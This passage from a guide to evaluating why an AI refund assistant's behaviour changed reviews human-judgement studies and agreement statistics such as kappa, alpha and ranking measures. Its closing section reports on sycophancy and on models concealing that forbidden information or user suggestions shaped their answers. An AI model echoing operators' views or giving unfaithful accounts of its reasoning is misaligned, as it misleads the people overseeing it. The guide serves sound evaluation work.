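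5. Note the operator's role, experience with the system, part in any of the edits, and any evidence seen outside the packet.
6. Reveal the assistant's stated reasons only after every operator has answered about every case. Save any change of mind as a second answer beside the first.

Operators answer the open question before they see the list of codes, because a list suggests causes they had not considered and omits any that nobody thought to include. For example, one member of staff might write that the shop changed its returns page in the same week, which no code covers. The team still needs the codes, because it can't compare free text with the assistant's stated reason until somebody has sorted the text into categories. Operators should be able to tick several codes, since some may blame both the instruction and the update. They also rate each cause as a percentage, so the team can check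 later whether causes rated at 80% turn out to be real about 80% of the time.

*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents recover from errors, used similar rules when two of its researchers checked labels that an AI had assigned. Each worked alone from a fixed packet, without seeing the AI's labels, and answered "Unsure" whenever the record didn't settle a question. To guard against hindsight, they judged each action by what the agent knew at the time. The two agreed with each other and with the AI on all 60 answers about ten cases. But both had helped build the benchmark, so outsiders given the same packet might agree less.

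It is better to ask several operators than one, because people reading the same material can disagree about what mattered. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to pick the step in a reasoning text that led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the text's layout, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so one reader's choice would have been a poor predictor of another's.

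The sixth step requires every case to be finished first because explanations have lasting effects. Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, showed people decision trees, which are charts of simple questions that approximate an AI's decisions. The trees helped people learn the AI's behaviour, and the benefit remained after the researchers took the trees away. An operator who reads the assistant's reason for one refund may likewise apply it to the next. Sometimes the team can't avoid seeing explanations early, because it noticed the change by talking to the assistant. The form should then record what each person had read so the analyst can keep those answers separate.

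### After-action review

The US Army devised the after-action review in the 1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader asks what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to do better. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, turned it into a seven-step form for one person assessing an AI agent. Their agent played a strategy game based on StarCraft II, but the steps carry over to refunds:

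| Step | In the game study | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | The facilitator explains the game and the evaluation | Explain the packet and the form |
| 2. Explain the objective | Winning the game | Settle routine refunds and refer doubtful ones |
| 3. What should happen? | The assessor says what the next rounds should bring | Which of these requests should the assistant approve? |
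| 4. What happened? | The assessor describes the rounds | Which did it approve? |
| 5. Why? | "Why do you think the rounds happened the way they did?" | Why did it refer the others? |
| 6. What follows from this case? | Would the assessor trust the agent with such decisions, and what should change? | The same questions |
| 7. What follows overall? | A closing questionnaire | What explains the change across all the cases? |

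Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each group of decisions. At step 5, the assessor gives a reason, notes anything good, bad or interesting on an index card, and only then receives the agent's explanation. Step 3 is just as useful for studying a change, because operators who write down what they expect before seeing the decisions can't later persuade themselves that they had predicted it when they hadn't.

In a first study with 11 students, most of those who commented said the questions kept their thinking organised. One student saw no need for help because they had played enough similar games. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the form improved anyone's judgement.

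Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran that comparison with 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. Everyone watched the agent lose a game and searched a diagram of its planning for ten bugs. In one bug, the agent predicted that its opponent would field two units of a certain type when the opponent had only one building to produce them. Before seeing the diagram, both groups predicted the agent's next move and then described what it did. The review group also wrote down why the agent had acted that way and what they would change. They then answered the same questions for each problem they found and stated how certain they were. They could also add a label.

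| | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Share of reports that were real bugs | 11.6% | 17.9% |

The review group found about three times as many bugs and was more accurate. The paper describes reviewers as almost six times as likely to find any given bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities.

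The experiment supports the form as a whole, but it can't show which part helped. The review group spent longer on the task and had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another, so thoroughness might explain the gain just as well as the written reasons do. Even with the form, people missed more than three-quarters of the bugs in a two-hour session, although the researchers had exaggerated some bugs to make them easier to see.

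The way the labels were sorted is a practical method for turning free text into reason codes. Two researchers independently sorted a fifth of the labels into categories and checked that they largely agreed, then one of them sorted the rest. People whose labels referred to the game, to AI or to arithmetic, such as "battlefield counting issues", tended to find more bugs than people who wrote "problem2" or "bored". Labelling by concept may have helped them spot patterns, or those who understood more may have written better labels.

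### Finding influences in reasoning text

An operator who reads the assistant's reasoning text usually tries to work out which considerations led to the decision. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school arithmetic problems, and split each reasoning text into sentences, which they called steps. To find out whether an earlier step influenced a later one, they deleted only the earlier step and had the model write the later one again.

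Let *q* be the problem, *S* all the steps before the target, and *c* one of those steps. If *M*(*q*, *S*) is the next step the model writes, the target depends on *c* when

*M*(*q*, *S*) ≉ *M*(*q*, *S* without *c*)

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The step just before the target can't serve as *c*, because a model that has lost its latest sentence will simply write it again. The researchers ran everything at temperature zero on the same hardware, so that the deletion would be the only difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. Ratings of 2 or less counted as a change, ratings of 8 or more counted as no change, and the test left out everything in between.

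Eighty people with university degrees answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target step and marked four earlier steps, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. The participants also saw how the target would begin after that deletion. On average, they chose the correct step 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

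Combining their answers helped only a little. The most popular choice was correct on 40% of all 50 questions, and also on 40% of the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed. The paper's abstract gives 42% for questions with high agreement, but the 40% in the body is safer because 42% isn't possible with 25 questions (10 correct answers make 40% and 11 make 44%). The approximate 95% interval for those 25 questions is 21% to 59%, so even the choices that most people agreed on may have been no better than guesses.

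In one question, DeepSeek-R1 had worked out that 16 glasses would cost $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Participants most often chose the step that calculated the discounted price of a glass, but the correct answer was the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model stated the total instead of checking its work.

The study used simple arithmetic problems, which limits what it shows. In another problem, a runner does sprints of 60 metres, and the target step reads "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally choose the earlier step that mentions the distance. Deleting that step changed nothing, because the model could still read the distance in the problem itself. The correct answer was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, so a reader who chose the distance would have been marked wrong despite identifying a likely source of the information.

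Deleting one step at a time can also miss influences. If two steps contain the same fact and either is enough to produce the output, deleting only one has no effect. The researchers could have tested for this by deleting every copy of the fact at once.

A step can also change without changing the conclusion. In a problem about a dance class, the target step divided 16 by 4. After the deletion, the model began to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which gives the same number, but the test still counts this as an influence. An operator usually wants to know what changed the decision, and someone could understand that well without being able to predict how the model would phrase its next sentence.

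Participants answered 37.8% of the DeepSeek questions correctly but only 20.9% of the Qwen questions, which is worse than guessing. Their usual ways of reading seem to have led them away from the right step in Qwen's texts. Two models are too few to tell which result is more typical, and harder problems might give different results.

Levy and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people can't trace the influence of single sentences by reading. Their evidence is weaker on whether an operator can choose between a new instruction and a model update as the cause, because the participants knew nothing about the models except what they read. The refund team has experience with its assistant and a list of what changed.

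### Judging an update after giving feedback

Operators often judge changes they helped to make, as the refund team does when it assesses its own instruction. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this situation with an agent that moved around a grid. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every move.

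In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then chose a replacement from a small bank of trained agents, picking the one that agreed best with all the corrections so far. The replacement could be better or worse than the old agent, and the researchers told the participants so. They recruited 308 people, excluded those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check, and analysed the remaining 280 in four groups:

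- **Notice only (69 people):** the system announced the update and adopted it automatically.
- **Same board (62):** participants saw the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- **Random board (76):** they saw both agents on a board chosen at random.
- **Largest difference (73):** they saw both agents on the board where their scores differed most.

Participants in the last three groups could accept or reject each update. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the participant picked the agent with the higher average score across 18 boards. The largest-difference group chose correctly most often, and its advantage was greatest for harmful updates. It judged 72.7% of these correctly, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group. The same-board group was better only at judging whether the agent had improved on the board it had corrected.

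Solomon and colleagues attribute the errors to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. The same-board group accepted 58% of the harmful updates, but some of those may have looked good on the only board it saw. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, while 65% improved the average across all boards, so an update could help on the corrected board and make the agent worse elsewhere. Expecting an improvement was also reasonable, since it was right about two times in three. The study had no group that judged updates made from someone else's corrections, so it can't show how much of the tendency came from people's attachment to their own feedback.

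Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to their accuracy. The same-board and largest-difference groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations. Participants in the same-board group felt more strongly that they could see how their feedback had changed the agent, although they were much worse at catching harmful updates.

The refund team could easily make the same mistake. Staff who rewrote the instruction after a few doubtful refunds will tend to check it on similar refunds, where it may work well. Their packet should also include the requests on which the old and new versions differ most, along with a random sample, because the largest differences alone would make the change look bigger than it was.

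### How an explanation shifts judgement

Researchers have to record people's judgements more than once to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it accompanies. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this with 27 students, who solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. Each student answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation, which was either a written account or a heat map.

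| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. If the researchers had recorded only the final stage, they might have credited the explanation with both gains.

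Initial confidence also predicted whether students would change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% of the time when they had been most confident. This is another reason to ask operators for their confidence at the start, since an unsure operator's second answer may be little more than a copy of the system's.

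In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues assigned 100 people to five groups. Four of the groups had help from an AI that was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. The researchers measured *error recovery*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people rejected in favour of the right one. People who read written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option.

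The test across all four assisted groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .055), although the gap looks large. The two groups also saw answers from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the explanations and a specialised puzzle-solving network for the probabilities, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

With logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), the written explanations had the opposite effect. Among 80 people in four groups, those who read the explanations recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors and had an overall accuracy of 72.5%. Those who saw only the AI's answers recovered from 27.5% of its errors and had an overall accuracy of 48.5%. One likely reason is that people can check a verbal argument against the wording of the question, which is harder to do with a visual pattern. Similarly, participants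 in Sun's fact-checking experiment said that when an explanation didn't fit the evidence, comparing the two helped them notice the AI's mistake.

The gain doesn't always appear, even for this kind of question. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people similar problems and showed them the AI's answer alone, with its full reasoning text or with a summary of the reasoning. People who saw the summary did about as well as those who saw only the answer.

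Explanations can also increase people's trust in wrong predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when it explained them, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. People's overall accuracy barely changed.

An operator can seldom check an assistant's explanation of a change. If the assistant says that the new instruction told it to be careful, the operator can confirm that the instruction contains those words. But the words would be there whether or not they had any effect, so finding them can make the operator more confident in the explanation without providing any evidence about the cause.

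### Preferred formats and error detection

The layout of an explanation matters as well as its content. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six formats, and planted one error in some of the texts. The 50 participants tried to find the error or recognise that there was none, and later chose the format they preferred.

| Format | Preferred it | Found the planted error | Reported an error in a correct text |
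|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Several attempts and a majority answer | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Readers found errors far more often in plain steps, which were slightly less popular. Operators' opinions about which explanations are clearest are therefore a poor basis for choosing a format.

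The false alarm rates are weaker evidence because each is based on fewer than 50 judgements, as each participant judged only one text per format in this task. Rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 false alarms in 26 texts and 5 in 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The detection rates don't all cover the same material, because the researchers could plant errors in only two formats for the general-knowledge problems, the series of smaller problems and the template.

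### Expecting a system to think like a person

Operators also bring expectations of their own to an explanation. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people expect an AI to decide as they would, and interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. In the study, people guessed which of two labels an image classifier had given a picture. The theory describes their belief with Bayes' rule:

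*P*(*c* | *e*) = *p*(*e* | *c*) *P*(*c*) / Σ *p*(*e* | *c*′) *P*(*c*′)

*P*(*c*) is how likely the person thinks label *c* is before seeing any explanation, and *P*(*c* | *e*) is how likely it seems after explanation *e*. The sum covers both labels. The term *p*(*e* | *c*) depends on how closely the explanation resembles the person's own for that label:

*p*(*e* | *c*) = λ exp[−λ(1 − *s*)]

Here *s* is the similarity, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how quickly the term falls as the two explanations diverge.

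The researchers measured each part separately, using 89 pictures, 59 of which the classifier had mislabelled. One group guessed the classifier's label without help, which gave *P*(*c*). Other people outlined the regions of each picture that they would consider important for each label, which gave the explanations for comparison. Another group guessed the label after seeing a heat map of the regions that had influenced the classifier. Across the pictures, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with this group's guesses.

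The study was about picture labels, and nobody has shown that people reason the same way about why a system changed. If they do, the refund team could become too sure of its first idea. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 70% chance that the instruction caused the change and a 30% chance that the update did. The assistant's explanation closely resembles what the operator would say if the instruction were to blame (*s* = 0.9), but not what they would say if the update were (*s* = 0.2). With λ = 2, the operator's belief in the instruction rises from 70% to about 90%.

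If the assistant would cite the instruction in either case, the belief should stay at 70%. The operator should ask how likely the *assistant* is to give this explanation under each cause, not how likely a person would be to.

Staff could also project their own reactions onto the assistant, which would distort the judgement they record before seeing its explanation. An instruction to check carefully would make them more cautious, so they may expect it to have the same effect on the assistant. They have no similar experience to draw on when considering a change to a model's weights. Hiding the stated reason prevents it from reinforcing their expectation but does not remove that expectation.

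### What weight the judgement can bear

The weight given to an operator's judgement should depend on how often the operator correctly identifies a cause that someone else already knows. The refund team can measure this by having a colleague prepare batches of decisions, some made with only the instruction changed and others with only the model changed. The colleague should first confirm that each change affects the decisions, since otherwise there is no cause to find. Operators then name the cause for each batch without being told which change was made.

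Suppose an operator blames the instruction in 80% of the batches where it was the cause, but also in 60% of those where the model was the cause. If the two causes were equally likely beforehand, this operator's verdict that the instruction was the cause raises the probability of that from 50% to only 57% (0.8/1.4). The same verdict would raise it to 89% if it came from a second operator who also had the 80% rate but wrongly blamed the instruction in only 10% of the batches where the model was the cause.

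Agreement among operators is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. If three staff members have all read the same release note, for example, their judgements are not independent. In the study by Levy and colleagues, most of the widely shared answers were wrong.

A judgement that hasn't been checked in this way can still help decide what to test. Operators may know about causes that don't appear in any log, such as a sale that brought in unusual requests or a colleague's edit to the returns page. A low-confidence suggestion can be worth testing if the test is easy to run, and the two-by-two comparison can then settle questions that the operators can't answer themselves.

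Operators have authority on what they intended. A controlled test might show that the new instruction lowers approvals by 5 points, but not whether the team wanted that. Fewer approvals of honest small refunds are a fault if the team wrote the instruction to catch fraud, but not if it wanted staff to see more of these requests. Khanna and colleagues similarly define an agent's failure as a decision that isn't good enough by the standards of the person relying on it, because many tasks have no other standard.

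People's memory of what they intended can change once they know the result, so the team should record the purpose of each edit when making it. The form should list "What did you want this edit to do?" and "What do you think caused the change?" as separate questions. The people who corrected the agent in the grid presumably knew what they wanted from it, but many still accepted updates that made it worse.

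## Scoring agreement between the operator and the system

Once the refund team has written down its own reasons, it can compare them with the assistant's. The right measure depends on whether the reasons are codes from a list, highlighted words, rankings or free text.

### One reason code per change

The simplest comparison uses a single yes-or-no question: did the new instruction cause the change? Suppose the team collects 100 changes in the assistant's behaviour, each affecting a different kind of request. For each change it records whether the assistant blames the instruction, whether the operator does, and whether a controlled test confirms it. These counts are invented:

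| Assistant blames the instruction | Operator blames the instruction | Test confirms it | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 25 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 5 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | Yes | No | 5 |
| No | No | Yes | 5 |
| No | No | No | 10 |

The assistant and the operator give the same answer for 80 of the 100 changes, so their *raw agreement* is 80%. But each of them blames the instruction 75% of the time, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the evidence. Two judges with those habits would agree by chance on 62.5% of changes (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

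κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The last column gives an approximate 95% interval:

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa | Interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and operator | 80% | 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| Assistant and test | 60% | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.36 |
| Operator and test | 60% | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.36 |

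The assistant and the operator agree with each other much more closely than either agrees with the test. In 30 of the 80 cases where they agree, both are wrong. When the assistant names the instruction as the cause, the test confirms it 60% of the time (45 of 75). When the operator names it too, that rises only to 62% (40 of 65), so the operator's agreement adds almost no evidence that the instruction was the cause.

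If the operator and the system had the same error rates but made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 64 changes. They agreed on more than that, which suggests that they share an assumption, perhaps that an instruction to be careful always makes an assistant more cautious.

A team short of time might run tests only where it disagrees with the assistant. Here that would find only 10 of the assistant's 40 errors, because the other 30 are in cases where the two agree. The team should therefore also test a random sample of those cases.

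Cohen's kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every eye passed. When the researchers rearranged the counts so that about half the eyes passed, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

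The low value was still partly deserved. The vets agreed on only one failing eye and disagreed on seven others. To show this, Kowalska and colleagues calculate agreement separately for each answer. If *a* is the number of cases where both say yes, *d* the number where both say no, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of disagreement, then

- Agreement on yes = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)
- Agreement on no = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*)

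The vets' agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on failures. Agreement between the refund assistant and its operator is 87% when the answer is "the instruction" and 60% when it is "something else".

### Several operators and missing answers

Kappa compares two judges who have both answered every case. When several operators take part and some skip cases, the usual measure is *Krippendorff's alpha*:

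α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For reason codes, *D*ₒ is how often two answers to the same case differ, and *D*ₑ is how often two answers drawn at random from the whole collection would differ. Suppose 25% of same-case pairs differ and the instruction is the reason given in 75% of all answers. *D*ₑ is then about 0.375 (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), and alpha is 0.33. Alpha also works for percentages and rankings, where it can give large differences more weight than small ones.

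Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, randomly deleted up to half the ratings in simulated data. The average error of Krippendorff's alpha stayed below 1%. Fleiss' kappa, another measure for several raters, uses only the cases that everyone rated, and its error exceeded 20% when half the ratings were missing. Zapf and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for alpha with the bootstrap, which involves drawing whole cases at random with replacement, recalculating alpha, repeating this about 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the results.

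However, operators seldom skip cases at random. If they skip the hard ones, alpha measures their agreement only on the easy ones. "Don't know" answers raise a similar problem. If the team treats "don't know" as a code, two operators who both give that answer count as agreeing. If the team treats it as missing, the score leaves out their uncertainty. It is worth calculating alpha both ways.

Alpha does not separate systematic bias from random error either, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out. The team should also check how often each operator uses each code, in case one always blames the update.

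### Highlighted words

Some systems explain a decision by highlighting words in the input. Operators can highlight the same text, and the team can then compare the two sets of words, *A* and *B*:

- Intersection over union (IoU) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|
- F1 = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

IoU is the number of words that both the operator and the system highlighted, divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted. F1 divides the number of shared words by the average size of the two sets of highlighted words.

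*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three people highlighted the words that made a post about immigration offensive or hateful. The first marked six words and the second eight, with five in common. Their IoU is 5/9, or 0.56, and their F1 is 10/14, or 0.71. F1 is always higher than IoU unless the sets are identical or share nothing, so a score is hard to interpret unless the measure is named.

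Researchers often set a pass mark for a match, such as an IoU of at least 0.5. The first two people would pass, but the second and third shared four words out of nine (0.44) and would fail. A third measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, avoids a fixed cut-off. It uses the importance score the system gives each word, and is higher when the system ranks the words people chose above the rest.

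The choice of measure can reverse a result. In Muscato and colleagues' experiments, one way of training a classifier scored lower than another on the pass-mark measure (0.14 against 0.50) but higher on the ranking measure (0.75 against 0.44). None of the three measures takes meaning into account, so if the assistant highlights "late" and the operator highlights "overdue", the two words don't count as agreement.

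### Ranked reasons

An operator may prefer to rank the possible causes. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about software that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. What mattered to most of them was whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. The researchers based several measures on these answers, including:

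- **Top-*k* overlap:** the number of features that appear in both top-*k* lists, divided by *k*.
- **Rank agreement:** the number that appear in both lists at the same position, divided by *k*.
- **Rank correlation:** Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *n* is the number of ranked features and *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks.
- **Pairwise rank agreement:** the share of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

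Suppose the operator ranks the causes as update, instruction, tools, customers and chance, and the assistant gives the same list with the first two swapped. Their top-two overlap is 100%, their rank correlation is 0.9, and they put nine of the ten pairs in the same order. But they disagree about the main cause, which the team needs to know before it undoes anything. Only rank agreement, which is zero for the top two, shows this disagreement.

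Overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features in a dataset that had only seven. Two random top-five lists from that dataset would share 71% of their features on average (5/7), and any two would share at least 60%. In general, the average chance overlap between two top-*k* lists is *k* divided by the number of features.

The team should also record whether each cause counted for or against the decision. One data scientist described two explanations of a loan denial that both cited the applicant's bankruptcy, one as a reason for the denial and the other as a reason against it. A measure based only on feature names would have scored the two explanations as agreeing.

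### Free text and model judges

Most stated reasons are free text, so two people should code them independently, using a codebook that defines each code. Mixing the assistant's reasons with the operators' and removing the names helps prevent coders from coding one reason to match another.

A team with thousands of explanations to score may use a language model as the judge, but even a fairly accurate judge can distort the result. Suppose the assistant and the operator agree on 80% of changes, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of miscoding each reason. Measured agreement falls to about 69%. If the judge instead codes every vague reason as "the instruction", measured agreement may be too high.

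*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compares its judge's labels with those of two experts. The first expert coded 320 model responses using the judge's codebook, and the second coded 100 of them without seeing either set of labels. On the hardest question, which had four possible codes, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. The paper suggests the distinctions themselves were difficult. But where both experts agreed, the judge chose their code only 44.9% of the time, so it often failed on responses that people found clear. Merging the four codes into two raised that figure to 85.2%.

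The judges in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did better. In deciding whether a model had merely memorised a law, the judge agreed with the combined labels of five experts at a kappa of 0.77, within the range for pairs of experts (0.62 to 0.88). For a five-level score, exact agreement was only 66.7%, but weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.84. Nearly all disagreements were by one level.

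A judge can still fail on rare categories. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by programming agents, compared Gemini 3 Flash's judgements with people's. Kappa was 0.85 for the file-reading category but −0.02 for exhausting resources, which the agents seldom did. The paper attributes the low value to this rarity, but the judge and the people still disagreed about the few violations that occurred, and those are the cases an operator would most want to catch.

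Using several model judges is no substitute for checking them against people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that its model judges followed a shared pattern that did not match the human annotators' judgements.

### How operators' disagreement limits the score

If two operators agree on the cause of only 65% of changes, an assistant that agrees with one of them 65% of the time does as well as a colleague would. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) therefore uses the agreement between experts as the benchmark for models, and warns against treating the experts' typical answer as the truth on subjective tasks. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds the model to the pool of human raters and calculates alpha for the mixed group. If alpha falls well below its value for the people alone, the model's ratings differ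 from people's ratings more than those differ from each other.

For numerical judgements, such as the percentages on the refund team's form, there is a formula for the limit. If *R*₁ is the correlation between two operators' ratings, the reliability of an average over *k* operators is

*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ / [1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁]

and the highest correlation an outsider can expect to reach with that average is √*R*ₖ. If two operators' ratings correlate at 0.4, the ceiling is 0.63 against one operator and 0.88 against the average of five. An assistant that scores 0.60 against one operator is close to the maximum. A score of 0.90 should arouse suspicion, because the assistant has probably seen that operator's opinion or shares that operator's mistakes.

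Operators can rate consistently and still be a poor standard for scoring a system. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had language models rate 1,600 news summaries that two panels of people had already rated. The largest model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of three experts and at 0.04 with the average of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the others, so they weren't answering at random. Their ratings varied with the news article, whereas the experts' also varied with the system that wrote the summary. On coherence, the reliability ceiling was about 0.9 for both panels, so a researcher could not have told from the reliability figures that the panels disagreed.

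Narayanan can't say why the panels differed, because the experts had more training and also saw one another's scores before a second round of rating. The same model looks accurate or useless depending on the panel. The refund team could have the same problem if its engineers and customer-service staff explain changes differently.

One reference reason is not enough when several reasons are valid. If the instruction and the update both contributed to a change, one operator may reasonably name the first and another the second. An assistant that names the update would then score 0 or 1 depending on which operator the team asked.

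A majority vote can discard a valid minority view. Three people marked words in the post about immigration, and the vote kept exactly the six words that the first person had marked. It dropped three words that only the second person had marked, including "idiot". The second person was also the only one to label the post offensive rather than hate speech, so the vote removed the evidence for that label.

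Counting a match with any one operator as agreement is too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. If each of five operators independently has a 20% chance of choosing a certain code, an assistant that always gives that code will match at least one of them on 67% of changes. A fairer score is the share of operators who gave the assistant's reason, averaged over all changes. The team can calculate the same score for each operator against the others and use it as the standard for the assistant.

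### When the system repeats what the operator expects

An assistant can score perfectly by repeating the operator's opinion. If the assistant in the example did this every time, its kappa with the operator would rise from 0.47 to 1, but its kappa with the test would stay at 0.16.

Language models are known to tend to agree with their users, which is called *sycophancy*. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. People also rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted the models more.

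Sycophancy can arise even when nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which users are less likely to check an answer that is close to what they expected. The system therefore does best by tilting its answers toward the user's expectations, sometimes further than its own information justifies. This tilt does not come from an incentive to look reliable, which in this model pushes a system that is less reliable than advertised to exaggerate, moving its answers away from what the user expected. The refund team therefore has another reason to test some of the explanations it already believes.

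Training can have a similar effect when the judge sees only the text of an explanation. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a small Llama model algebra problems with their solutions and told it not to use the solutions. The model's accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the right solution than without it, but it admitted using the solutions only 1.6 points more often. The researchers then trained it on the preferences of reward models, which score responses in place of a person. The reward models gave correct answers lower scores when the model admitted breaking the rule. In seven of eight comparisons, across the algebra problems and a test of gender stereotypes, the trained model relied more on the forbidden information without a matching rise in admissions. Misleading explanations became less common when the researchers also gave the reward models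 evidence of whether that information had changed the answer.

An operator can't count on the system to disclose that it followed a suggestion. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. A model trained to acknowledge influence identified it with 74% accuracy in its reasoning text, compared with 50% for guessing, but did no better than guessing in its final answers. The reasoning text can also hide sycophancy. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), Feng, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning generally made final answers less sycophantic, but that models sometimes supported a sycophantic answer with one-sided arguments or faulty calculations.

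The team should therefore keep its opinion from the assistant, just as it keeps the assistant's explanation from the operators. For example, it should ask "Why did you refer this refund?" rather than "Why did the new instruction make you refer this refund?", which supplies an answer. Telling the assistant to ignore the team's opinion may not be enough. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models' reports about themselves changed when a tool's description promised relief from strain. Gemini and Grok still showed the effect after the researchers told them to disregard that language.

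The team can measure how much its own suggestion affects the assistant's explanation by asking about the same changes in separate conversations. In half of them, the team says it suspects the instruction, and in the other half it says it suspects the update. If the assistant blames the instruction 90% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second, the suggestion accounts for the 50-point difference, because the actual causes are the same in both.

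In the example, the operator and the test disagree on 40 changes, and the assistant sides with the operator on 30 of them (75%). Where the operator is right, the assistant agrees on 50 of 60 changes (83%). Its agreement therefore depends very little on whether the operator is right. An assistant that only repeated the operator's opinion would agree with the operator on 100% of changes in both groups, while a perfectly faithful one would agree on 0% in the first group and 100% in the second.

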